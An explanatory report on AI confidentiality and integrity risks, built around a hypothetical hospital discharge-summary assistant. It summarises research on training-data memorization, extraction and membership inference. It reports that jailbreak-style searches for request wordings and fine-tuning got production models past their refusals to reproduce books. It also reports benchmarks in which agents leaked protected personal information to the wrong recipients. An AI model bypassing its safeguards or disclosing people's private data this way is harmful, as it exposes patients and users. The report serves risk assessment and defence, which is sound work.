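# Confidentiality and integrity risks from the data AI systems need and the reasoning they hide

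## What do confidentiality and integrity mean for an AI system?

Confidentiality and integrity are two of the properties that computer security aims to protect. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those authorised to have it. Integrity means that data, models and outputs are correct and that nobody has altered them without authorisation. Hospitals had to keep paper files private and accurate before they had computers. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes both properties harder to protect. AI systems need large amounts of data, first for training and then for every task, and this data can reach the wrong people. People also cannot readily follow the computation that produces an AI system's outputs, so a wrong output may look exactly like a right one.

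A hypothetical hospital assistant illustrates both problems. The hospital builds it by further training a language model (an AI that produces text) on several years of its own patient notes. When a patient is about to go home, the assistant reads their record, drafts the discharge summary (the letter with the diagnosis, the treatment and the medicines to continue) and sends it to the family doctor.

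### The three security goals

Security specialists call confidentiality, integrity and availability the CIA triad. Availability means that authorised users can reach data and systems when they need them. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), a paper from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, gives an AI example of each goal failing. An attacker could break confidentiality by uncovering the training data of a medical prognosis model, integrity by making a system produce specific wrong outputs, or availability by making a spam filter block legitimate messages.

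For an AI system, confidentiality covers the model's learned weights, its training data, users' inputs and the model's outputs (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026, *AI Integrity*). Much of the research literature calls all of this "privacy". According to the US standards institute, NIST (2025), researchers who study attacks on machine learning use that word for both the theft of a model's internals and the exposure of the data behind it.

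This report doesn't discuss availability further, because AI systems' need for data and their opaque reasoning mainly affect confidentiality and integrity. Outages and floods of requests threaten availability, but they are hard to miss. If the assistant stops working, a doctor notices and writes the letter by hand. Providers also lose revenue and customers when a service goes down, and Banerjee and Aarne think this gives them enough reason to prevent it. Researchers often use the term "availability attack" for corrupting training data so badly that the model becomes useless. This report treats such attacks as integrity attacks because, as Berghoff and colleagues point out, they violate the integrity of outputs on a large scale.

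### Three meanings of "integrity"

Suppose a discharge summary gives a dose of 50 milligrams when the patient takes 5. If somebody changed the figure in the record before the assistant read it, the integrity of the data failed. The chapter *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* in Almada's *Law & Compliance in AI Security & Data Protection*, an online textbook for the European Data Protection Board, also counts accidental alteration as a failure of integrity, so the change would count even if a clerk made it by mistake.

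Now suppose the record was right and the model wrote 50 anyway. The data kept its integrity but the output did not, although nobody tampered with anything. Some definitions exclude this case. Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modification, and NIST reserves "integrity violation" for deliberate interference, not ordinary inaccuracy. These definitions suit a catalogue of attacks but are less well suited to a hospital, where a patient who takes ten times the dose is harmed just as much if the error was unintentional. For outputs, the useful definition of integrity is the wider one, which requires them to be correct as well as untampered with. That takes two kinds of check, because a digital signature can show that a file has not changed since somebody signed it, but not that the file was correct when they did.

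Safety engineers use "integrity" in another sense. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), covers systems whose job is to prevent harm, such as emergency stops and infusion pumps. In that field, safety integrity is how reliably a system performs its safety function, stated as a permitted failure rate, so it is a matter of degree. One wrong dose in ten thousand summaries may or may not be within the hospital's limit, and a single bad letter isn't enough to show whether the system meets it. The guide uses "integrity" for untampered components in its security chapter and for failure rates in its verification chapter. From here on, "safety integrity" refers to the failure-rate sense.

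### Safety and security

An accident or an attack can cause the same wrong dose, but the two call for different defences. In *The Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence*, another chapter of his textbook, Almada defines safety as the prevention of harm that involves no attacker, and security as the prevention of malicious interference. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) add in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that safety work mostly protects the world from the system, while security work mostly protects the system from people who would exploit it.

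In practice, safety and security require different ways of estimating risk. Suppose the assistant misreads one unusual layout of the medicines table, which appears in one record in a million. With enough past records, the hospital can estimate that rate and may decide to accept the risk. But an attacker who learns of the flaw can produce the layout every time. Qi and colleagues make the general point that probabilities drawn from past failures work tolerably well for accidents, but attacks require planning for the worst case. A good score on ordinary patient records is therefore evidence about safety but very little evidence about security.

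A hospital therefore cannot assume that a safe AI assistant is secure, or that a secure one is safe. Developers train models to avoid harmful answers and put filters around them. Qi and colleagues observe that these measures reduce accidental harm but that attackers still get around them. An assistant can also be secure against outsiders and still leave out a patient's allergies. According to the IET guide, nobody can guarantee that an insecure system is safe, and a secure system is not necessarily safe. Many real harms would involve both safety and security. If somebody alters a record, which is a security failure, a patient can take the wrong dose, which is the kind of harm that safety work exists to prevent.

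Researchers don't agree on how to use the terms "AI safety" and "AI security". Some treat attacks as part of AI safety, while some security specialists treat safety as part of security. The disagreement matters mainly when policymakers write rules. Qi and colleagues worry that academics may ask for "AI safety" regulation with attackers in mind, and that policymakers may then write rules that don't address attackers.

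### How a language model learns and writes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number. Given a sequence of tokens, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. This calculation is a very long series of arithmetic operations that use fixed numbers called parameters, or weights. Large language models have billions of parameters, which the IET guide defines as internal variables that affect how a model computes its outputs.

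Nobody types these numbers in. Training starts from parameters that produce nonsense and runs over an enormous body of text. At each position the software compares the model's probabilities with the token that really came next, then nudges the parameters so that this token would have been a little more probable. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss, which for one position is

loss = −ln *p*(actual next token | all the tokens before it).

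If the notes read "the patient went home on warfarin" and the model gave "warfarin" a probability of 0.02, the loss at that point is about 3.9. A small adjustment to the model that raises the probability to 0.03 lowers the loss to about 3.5. After a great many such adjustments, the model has learned grammar, medical vocabulary and much else, because all of these help predict the next token. Fine-tuning repeats the procedure on a smaller, more specialised collection, such as the hospital's old patient notes. Sometimes the easiest way to lower the loss on a passage is to store it nearly whole, which researchers call memorization.

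The model writes by running the same calculation with its parameters fixed. The software picks one of the probable tokens, often with some randomness, adds it to the sequence and calculates again. A letter of several hundred words takes several hundred rounds or more, and two runs on the same record can produce different letters. The sequence at the start of the task is called the context. It contains everything the model has to read for that task, including instructions, documents, tool results and stored memory. All of it arrives as one stream of tokens, and the arithmetic handles the hospital's instructions in the same way as a sentence in a scanned referral letter, even though they come from different sources.

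Many models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before giving an answer. The model generates the tokens in this trace the same way it generates any others. A trace is faithful if it names the factors that actually caused the answer, and researchers need experiments to test whether it does.

Reading a neural network's parameters directly, instead of the trace, does not reveal its rules the way reading a program's code does. In an ordinary program, a competent programmer can find the line that sets the dose and see why it gave 50. In a neural network, each parameter affects a great many outputs and each output depends on a great many parameters, so no single number stands for a rule such as "halve the dose if the kidneys are failing". Berghoff and colleagues conclude that even someone who understands how developers set up the training cannot translate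 the resulting network into terms that explain how it operates. Their smallest example, a network from the 1990s that reads handwritten digits, has about 60,000 parameters. Researchers have since identified some of what goes on inside much larger models, but nobody can read through a whole model and follow how it works.

Opacity has legal causes too. A supplier may cite trade secrets and refuse to disclose how it configured or trained a model. *The Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence* notes that this can leave an organisation responsible for a system it has little ability to understand. Not every medical task needs an opaque model. Berghoff and colleagues report that, for data in tables, decision trees and lists of rules that a person can read perform better in most cases. However, a list of rules cannot write a passable discharge letter, so the hospital accepts an opaque model for that task.

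### Where the data sits in the hospital assistant

The IET guide sorts an AI system's data into four kinds: training data, used to train the model; test data, used to check it; input data, which the system processes; and experience data, which it collects in operation. A language model also holds data in places that are easier to overlook. Its parameters contain traces of the training data. The context holds material from several sources for one task, the reasoning trace may repeat parts of it, and logs can keep copies of everything long after the task ends. The table follows patient data through the assistant and shows accidents and attacks side by side.

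| Place | In the hospital assistant | How data could escape | How an output could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Past patient notes for fine-tuning | Somebody without authority copies the collection | Mistaken or planted notes teach the model errors |
| Test data | Notes that the hospital holds back to check the model | The hospital shares them with an outside tester who has no right to see them | Overlap with the training notes hides the model's weaknesses |
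| Parameters | The fine-tuned model | The model reproduces part of a former patient's note | Somebody alters the model or swaps it for another |
| Input data | The current patient's record | The assistant fetches more of the record than the task needs, or the wrong patient's | The record has an old list of medicines |
| Context | Instructions, record, scanned letters and tool results together | Details that the family doctor has no need of pass into the summary | Text that somebody planted in a letter acts as an instruction |
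| Reasoning trace | Working text before the summary | The trace repeats a diagnosis that the summary rightly omits | A plausible trace persuades a doctor to sign off a wrong dose |
| Output | The summary and its dispatch | The letter goes to the wrong practice | The letter omits an allergy |
| Logs and data from operation | Stored contexts, traces, drafts and doctors' corrections | Support staff or a supplier can read them for years | Uncorrected errors return as training data |

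Data is easier for the hospital to remove from some of these places than from others. The hospital can delete a log entry or a stored record, but it cannot identify and delete the parameters that one patient's note changed, because training spread the note's effect over the whole model. The IET guide warns that even a decommissioned system is likely to retain traces of the data it processed, and that somebody has to remove them.

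### Two causal claims

The first claim is that the need for data threatens confidentiality. A model's accuracy depends heavily on the amount and quality of its training data, and the most useful data for learning to write discharge letters is real patients' notes. Each collection or copy of those notes is one more thing to protect. The assistant also needs patient data after training, because it cannot summarise a record it is not allowed to read. The hospital can therefore limit the assistant's access but not remove it entirely.

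The second claim is that opaque reasoning threatens integrity. Opacity does not itself make an output wrong, and a readable program can also be full of mistakes, but opacity removes a means of catching them. Berghoff and colleagues hold that people can detect attacks on an opaque model essentially only from its incorrect behaviour, which may be hard to notice, and not by inspecting the model. Doctors' reasoning is opaque too, and Berghoff and colleagues grant that human judgement is error-prone, open to manipulation and hard to predict. But a fault in the model can recur in every summary the hospital sends, whereas one doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients.

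The two claims describe the main lines of influence, but there are others. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) treats a weakness in either the data or the model as a danger to the other, because corrupted data damages the model and a weak model exposes its data. The IET guide warns that leaked details of how a system behaves can help an attacker choose inputs that make it fail, so a loss of confidentiality can lead to a loss of integrity. A loss of integrity can also weaken confidentiality. Wang and Luan cite experiments in which corrupted training data made it easier to work out whose records a model had learned from.

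## How much of its training data can a model give away?

Language models reproduce some of their training text almost word for word and show hardly any trace of the rest. The hospital needs to know which would happen with a former patient's note. An outsider could learn about the note in two ways. Extraction means getting the model to write out part of it. Membership inference means working out from the model's behaviour that the note was in the training data, even if the model never reproduces it.

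### Why training leaves traces of single records

Most of the changes that training makes to a model's parameters help it predict many records at once. Thousands of notes contain "no known drug allergies", so the model learns the phrase from all of them, and leaving out any one note would change almost nothing. But when a note contains a rare surname or an unusual combination of diagnoses, no other record helps to predict it, so the model can lower its loss there only by adjusting to that one note. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (Jawad, Xiao and Wu, 2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had raised the probabilities of the hardest-to-predict words mainly for texts in the training set, while on easily predicted words, texts inside and outside the set looked much alike.

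The more often a model trains on a document, the stronger the trace the document leaves. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its data and training recipe. The researchers re-ran a 50-billion-token stage of its training with several thousand extra documents swapped in, and compared the result with the institute's own run, which lacked them. They chose each extra document at random from a pair similar in subject, length and difficulty. For scientific papers, one exposure raised the average natural logarithm of a token's probability by 0.023, relative to the paper left out of the pair. Thirty-two exposures raised it by 0.726, so the effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of exposures.

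Medical records are surprisingly repetitive. If doctors copy yesterday's note into today's, one patient's details may occur twenty times in the hospital's collection. In *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of repetition increased memorization in booking bots, whose training conversations repeated the customer's earlier details at each turn.

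Traces also fade as training continues. In the OLMo experiment, documents from early in the run kept at most about a fifth of their peak effect by the end, while documents from the last part kept about four-fifths. This is a problem for the hospital because fine-tuning comes last, so no later training weakens the traces of its notes.

The effect of model size is less clear. A larger model has more parameters in which to store details, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies that found size had a significant influence on memorization. But developers usually train larger models on more text, which has the opposite effect. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports that when model size and training data increased together, the risk of membership inference rose and fell irregularly, so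 the hospital can't assume that a small model will reveal less.

### The probability of generating a sequence

A model writes one token at a time, so the probability that it writes a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

*p*(sequence | prompt) = *p*(token 1 | prompt) × *p*(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × *p*(last token | prompt, all earlier tokens).

Suppose a passage from a patient's note has 50 tokens, and the model gives each one a probability of 0.9 given the tokens before it. The model would then generate the whole passage with a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, which is about once in 194 tries. If each token instead has a probability of 0.5, the passage's probability is 0.5⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵, so the model would almost never generate it in full.

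Someone who can repeat the request is more likely to get the passage. If a model generates a passage with probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the first passage, a 95% chance takes about 580 tries, which a script could run in minutes. For the second, reaching the same chance would take more than 100,000 years at a thousand tries a second.

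Multiplication also explains why repetition in the training data matters so much. Based on Banaei and colleagues' averages for scientific papers, a 50-token passage would become about three times as probable after one exposure and about 6 × 10¹⁵ times as probable after 32.

### When is a match evidence of memorization?

A model can produce a sentence from its training data without having memorized it, because the sentence may be a stock phrase or the prompt may have revealed it. A capable chatbot will repeat any sentence on request, whether or not it was in the training data. Subtler tests for memorization can fail in the same way. In one published method, researchers search for a short prompt that makes a model produce a given sentence, and treat success as a sign of memorization. The search succeeds for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026)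 showed in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that it also succeeds for a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model they tested was trained.

Their remedy is a matched comparison, which measures how often a model produces text that it cannot have memorized. They ran it on OLMo 2 32B, a larger relative of the model in Banaei and colleagues' experiment:

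1. Choose the training passages to test. They drew 5,000 from Wikipedia entries dated January 2021 to December 2023, which the model's training data included.
2. Choose comparable passages that the model has never seen. They drew 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after the training data ended.
3. Treat both groups identically. The model receives the first 50 tokens of a passage, and the researchers score how readily it produces the next 10 or the next 50.
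4. Decide what rate of false alarms to accept, and set a threshold from the unseen passages. With 5,000 of them and a rate of 1%, the threshold is the 50th-highest score in the unseen group.
5. Claim memorization only for training passages that score above the threshold.

An unseen passage chosen in the same way would then pass at most 1% of the time. A training passage that fails the test may still have left a trace that this prompt didn't bring out, so the test doesn't measure how many training passages it misses.

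Long exact matches are rarer than short ones but far better evidence of memorization. With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages exactly. It also reproduced 1.84% of the unseen passages, so about 24% of the apparent extractions were false positives, and 7.54% overstates the memorization rate. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single supposedly unseen passage that turned out to be in the training data.

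Researchers commonly require a match of 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they call it extraction. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, applied that standard to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. That figure came from prompting the models with detailed plot summaries, collecting 100 outputs for every excerpt, and counting any run of five matching words anywhere in the book. Cooper argues that such short runs occur by coincidence and that the summaries may have leaked the wording, but accepts the paper's separate finding of matches hundreds of words long.

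The 50-token rule keeps researchers from overclaiming memorization, but shorter matches can still harm patients. "HIV positive" is two words, far too short to prove memorization, but harmful if the assistant attaches it to the right name. The hospital can measure this risk better by holding back some comparable notes before fine-tuning, then comparing how often the model produces true details about patients inside and outside the training set.

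### Memorized text that nobody can extract

Cooper and colleagues also tested whole books on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They paired each book in the model's training data with a later one by the same author. For example, they paired *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, after removing the newer book's quotations from Poe's "The Raven", which the model had probably seen elsewhere. They used the highest score of any remaining 50-token passage in the newer book as the threshold for the older one.

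These thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. A 50-token passage reaches these tiny probabilities when its tokens have probabilities averaging about 0.29 to 0.38, and no passage of the author's own unseen prose exceeded them. The passage with a probability of 0.5 for every token has a total probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, almost a million times the strictest threshold. It would count as memorized even though nobody could extract it by prompting the model.

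By this test the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and practically none of *Killer Instinct*. But with 100,000 tries per passage, a user could expect to extract only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7% allowing for small differences. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the matched comparison and appears within a realistic number of tries.

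Which extraction attacks are realistic depends on the attacker's access. Someone who holds the weights can search for the most probable continuations instead of sampling at random, and Cooper and colleagues mention a method that extracts low-probability passages with about as much compute as 20 samples. Lemley and Cooper (2026) report in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that researchers used such a search to obtain a near-exact copy of the whole of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B, starting from a short snippet of its opening. A stolen copy of the hospital's model is therefore more dangerous than access to its chat window.

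### Whole books from commercial models

Commercial models have safeguards that open ones lack, including refusal training and output filters. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether these prevent extraction. In August and September 2025 they gave four models the opening words of a book, then repeatedly asked for the continuation without supplying any more of the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until an automated search found a wording of the request that worked.

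Their measure is the share of a book's words that the model produced in the right order, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best runs gave:

| Model | Share of the book | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
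| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table cannot be used to rank the companies. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, which shows that a safeguard worked there, but the model may still contain the later chapters.

Results varied as much between books as between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced 97.5% of *The Great Gatsby* and more than 94% of both *Frankenstein* and *1984*. But most experiments extracted 10% of the book or less. Grok 3 reproduced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, or about 3,700 words, and GPT-4.1 reproduced none of it. No model got past the first step with *The Duchess War*, a less famous novel, or with a book from July 2025, included because none of the models could have seen it.

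Famous books are a poor stand-in for patient notes because the internet holds many copies and quotations of them, and each one gives a model another chance to memorize the text. But the experiment shows that refusals and filters can fail to hold back heavily memorized text, so the hospital would be unwise to rely on those safeguards alone.

### Leakage in ordinary use

In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) measured how often models reproduce training text for people who aren't trying to obtain it. Using three open models, they generated 10,000 outputs in each setting and searched the complete training data for matches. When the prompt was an everyday sentence, 0.4–0.9% of outputs contained a match of 50 tokens or more, compared with 9.0–13.6% when the prompt was the beginning of a training document, which is the usual attack.

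The hospital's case lies between the two, because the assistant reads a patient record each time, and that record closely resembles the notes it learned from. Unfamiliar sentences from sources close to the training data produced long matches in 1.4–2.8% of outputs, and for every model this rate was higher than the rate for everyday sentences.

With no prompt, 1.9% to 41.4% of outputs contained long matches with the training data, depending on the model and the collection. These rates were often higher than those under attack. Most of the matching text was harmless and heavily duplicated, such as software licences, code and page templates, but some passages occurred only once in the training data. Barmina and colleagues studied only base models, which have had no further training to behave as assistants, and they warn against applying the rates to models that have.

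Real prompts also contain more than one sentence. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, placed a retrieved document before each of 50,000 openings of web texts and measured how the probability of the true continuation changed. Extraction fell overall, but many continuations stayed extractable whatever document came first, and a few became extractable only when a document was present. Testers who prompt the hospital's model with snippets alone would miss those few. The assistant can also disclose information from a record in its prompt, but that leak doesn't depend on memorization.

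### Leakage after fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues studied booking bots, which are closer to the hospital assistant because their developers had fine-tuned them on customers' conversations. At each turn, such a bot writes a short structured record of the customer's request, with details such as a name, a time and a phone number. The researchers had the bots generate many of these records, ranked them by how likely they were to come from the training data, and checked the top 100.

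Without any hint, up to 67% of the individual values and up to 26% of the complete records were genuine. With part of a record as a hint, these figures rose to 100% and over 70%. Someone who knows a patient's name and admission date but not the diagnosis has a similar hint.

These percentages are best cases, and the attack needs the bot's token probabilities, which many services hide. They measure how many guesses were right rather than how much of the training data was extracted. Some correct guesses also mean little because the values are so common. Any restaurant's data will include a table for 19:00, for example. The results for complete records are more worrying because guessing every field correctly by chance is much less likely.

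Fine-tuning can also expose what a model learned before the hospital received it. Cooper describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service. This made the model less likely to refuse requests, and the researchers then extracted passages from *New York Times* articles. The hospital's fine-tuning might unintentionally weaken a supplier's safeguards in the same way.

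### Membership inference

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a second model using only notes from its HIV clinic. An insurer has a copy of a letter about one of its customers and suspects it came from the clinic. If the insurer establishes that the letter was in the training data, it learns that the customer has HIV. This is possible even if the model never reproduces any training data and the letter doesn't mention HIV.

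The insurer would compute a score for the letter, such as the probability the model assigns to its words, and compare it with a threshold. Researchers usually summarise how well such scores work by the AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct detections against false alarms at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen outside record. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

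Hayes and colleagues ran the largest test of a strong attack. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on different random halves of a collection of web text. To judge whether a target model had been trained on a document, they checked whether it was more like the models trained on that document or the models trained without it. Few real attackers could afford this. Even so, the AUC stayed below 0.7 when models were trained in the usual way, with a single pass over an amount of text suited to their size. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Two passes over half as much text raised one small model's AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

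Fine-tuned models are easier targets. Jawad and colleagues fine-tuned several small models on half of a public set of clinical notes, then tried to identify which notes had been used. Their attack counts how many of the words that the fine-tuned model predicts worst are more probable than they were in the original model. It reached an AUC of 0.88 on the clinical notes and about 0.73 on a set of synthetic ones, though GPT-2, an older model, leaked less in both cases. A likely explanation is that the collection was small and came last in training, and that the attackers had the original model for comparison. The medical content wasn't the cause, because the attack scored as high as 0.95 on film reviews, and neither were repeated passes, because the models went through the data only once.

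The attack requires token probabilities and a closely matching original model. An outsider who sees only finished discharge summaries has neither. A supplier's employee might have both, and anyone who obtained the weights of a model that the hospital had built on a public one would have both.

An AUC is a poor measure of the risk to any one patient, because it averages over all thresholds, including those at which the attack wrongly flags many people. A better measure is the share of training records the attack catches when it wrongly flags only 1% of outside records. Banaei and colleagues had an ideal comparison, a near-identical model trained without the documents, and reached an AUC of 0.767 for documents the model had seen once, but they caught only 3.8% of those documents at a 1% false-alarm rate. In their best result on clinical notes, Jawad and colleagues caught 43% at the same rate.

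What these rates mean depends on how common membership is. If 200 of a region's 100,000 patients attended the clinic, an attack with the 3.8% rate would correctly flag about 8 of them and wrongly flag nearly 1,000 other people. That makes it useless for finding patients, but the insurer already suspects one customer. If it puts the chance of that customer's membership at 50%, a positive result raises that to 79% with the weaker attack and to about 98% with the stronger one.

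Training data is also easier to detect from several documents together than from one. When Banaei and colleagues compared the average score of 20 training documents with that of 20 outside documents, the AUC rose from 0.767 to 0.990. They warn that the outside documents must come from the same field, because training on some papers also made similar, unseen papers more probable. A patient with a long illness may have twenty notes in the training data, so the people with the most sensitive histories may also be the easiest to detect.

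The hospital has to test for extraction and membership inference separately, because Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how easily they could tell it was in the training data.

### Does a model contain its training data?

Courts and regulators have to decide whether a model still contains its training data or only learned from it. If it contains the data, rules on copying or personal information may apply to the weights, even if the model has not produced any output.

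Courts have so far disagreed about whether a model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025 a court in Munich found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics that it reproduced, while the English High Court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself a copy of Getty's photographs. The US Copyright Office agrees with the Munich court in principle, and regards anything contained in a model's weights as a fixed copy. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to ask instead whether a user can easily extract the work. By that test, Llama 3.1 70B contains the first Harry Potter book but probably not *Sandman Slim*, another novel in its training data, which they tried and failed to extract. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the lawsuits they discuss.

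Unlike copyright, which protects an author's wording, data protection law treats a diagnosis as personal data however the model phrases it, so a paraphrase or a two-word answer can be enough to disclose personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models store no personal data because their weights hold only statistical relationships between fragments of words.

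The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, rejected such a general answer in its Opinion 28/2024 that December, holding that authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, including by probabilistic methods, or obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider every means that the developer or someone else is reasonably likely to use. The Board looks for evidence in documentation and in tests against known attacks, including membership inference. If a model passes, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to running the model itself, although it still covers the patient records that the assistant reads.

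The answer now depends more on who holds the model. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that coded data about people may count as personal data for an organisation that can identify them but not for a recipient that has no reasonable way to do so. Two months later the European Commission proposed writing a similar test into the GDPR. The court case did not involve AI, but by the same logic a model's weights might be personal data for the hospital, which has the original notes, and anonymous for a company that only runs the model. Membership inference works so well on fine-tuned models that the hospital would struggle to call its assistant anonymous unless tests showed that the attack worked much less well on its own model.

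## What can leak from the data a system is given while it works?

A model that had memorized none of its training data could still leak a patient's secrets, because the assistant reads new records for every letter it writes. Hospitals often store diagnoses, test results and medicines in separate systems, so the assistant needs access to several of them. It would also need the hospital's email to answer a family doctor's follow-up questions, and a memory that lasts from one task to the next to remember that one practice wants short letters. Office assistants need the same kind of access. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) test AI agents, assistants that carry out tasks by operating other software, on tasks that involve an average of 2.3 applications, such as email and a calendar.

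The data an assistant is given can leak in three ways. The model may share something it shouldn't, an attacker may manipulate the model into sharing data, or the company that runs the assistant may keep a copy that other people later obtain.

### Contextual integrity

An assistant may use the same patient record to write a letter to her family doctor and a note telling her employer that she was in hospital. Her epilepsy diagnosis belongs in the letter but not in the note. A filter that searches for medical terms cannot distinguish appropriate disclosure from a leak, because the word "epilepsy" is the same in both.

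Contextual integrity, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004, judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. It describes each flow by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and on what terms it is shared. With a discharge summary, for example, a hospital sends a patient's diagnosis to her family doctor so that the doctor can continue her treatment. Changing one feature, such as the recipient, can turn a proper flow into a violation. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical data that a patient would expect a physician to see, but not a loan officer. Despite its name, the theory is about privacy, not whether data is correct.

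Many of these norms are unwritten, which makes them hard to enforce with access permissions. Suppose a nurse has noted that the patient is thinking of leaving her husband, who has the same family doctor. The assistant is allowed to read the nursing notes and write to the doctor, so no access rule stops it from including the remark in the letter. The assistant can also share too little. Withholding an allergy from the doctor protects nobody's privacy and may injure the patient, so a useful test has to cover what the assistant wrongly leaves out as well as what it wrongly reveals.

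### How often do models share too much?

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured both mistakes in 125 simulated office tasks. In each task, an employee asks an agent to write to a superior, a subordinate, a close colleague, someone elsewhere in the organisation or an outsider. The agent's searches return realistic emails and meeting transcripts, which normally contain four items the recipient needs and four the recipient should not see. Another model checks which items the agent passed on. Leakage is the share of sensitive items disclosed, conveyance is the share of needed items delivered, and a violation is any task in which at least one sensitive item is disclosed. A message with all four needed items and one sensitive item would score 100% for conveyance and 25% for leakage, and count as a violation.

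The nine models, all from 2024 and 2025, committed violations in between 15.8% (DeepSeek-R1) and 50.9% (Grok-3) of tasks. But DeepSeek-R1 delivered only 53% of what recipients needed, so part of its low rate came from sharing less information overall. GPT-5 delivered 93% and committed violations in 27.8% of tasks. The models leaked more to superiors than to subordinates, and generally more to people inside the company than to outsiders, which suggests that they roughly match what they share to who should know it.

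GPT-5 leaked more when the user gave ordinary instructions stressing that the task was important and asking for a thorough job. When the user also listed sources to use, without checking them for sensitive content, the violation rate nearly doubled and the agent delivered less of what the recipient needed. A doctor who types "be thorough and use the nursing notes" could unintentionally have the same effect.

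Instructions to be discreet helped only a little. When Fu and colleagues told GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information, violations fell from 27.8% to 21.3%, a difference of about eight tasks, but conveyance of needed content also fell, from 93% to 81%. When they asked the model to consider the roles of sender and recipient before writing, the violation rate was 22.1% and conveyance was 85%. In a discharge summary, the missing content could easily do more harm than the leaks the instruction prevented.

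Newer models still have this problem. In October 2026 Guo and colleagues published AgentCIScope, a set of 936 tasks in simulated versions of 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. For each task they decided in advance which facts had to stay hidden from whom. They protected a fact only if a model judged that sharing it was wrong in each of three roles, which ranged from very private to unconcerned about privacy. They also had a model check each set of protected facts against the text of a privacy law. The agents did not see these rules.

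In one task, a recruiting coordinator asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, for an update on job candidates to send to an engineering manager. The agent found a background check that mentioned a candidate's 2017 misdemeanour and copied it into the email, though the manager had no right to see it. But the coordinator had asked for the source's own wording on anything that affected a candidate's standing, and a human assistant might have made the same mistake.

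The researchers tested 12 agents built from eight models and four frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools). The table shows six of them. A task counts as a leak if at least one protected fact reached someone who should not have had it.

| Model | Framework | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
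| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Kimi K3 | OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

Over five runs, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once in 46% of tasks (last column). If every task had carried the same 32.5% risk on every run, that figure would have been about 86%, so the same tasks must have leaked repeatedly. A hospital that tests its assistant on typical letters could therefore hope to find many of the situations that cause leaks before they affect patients.

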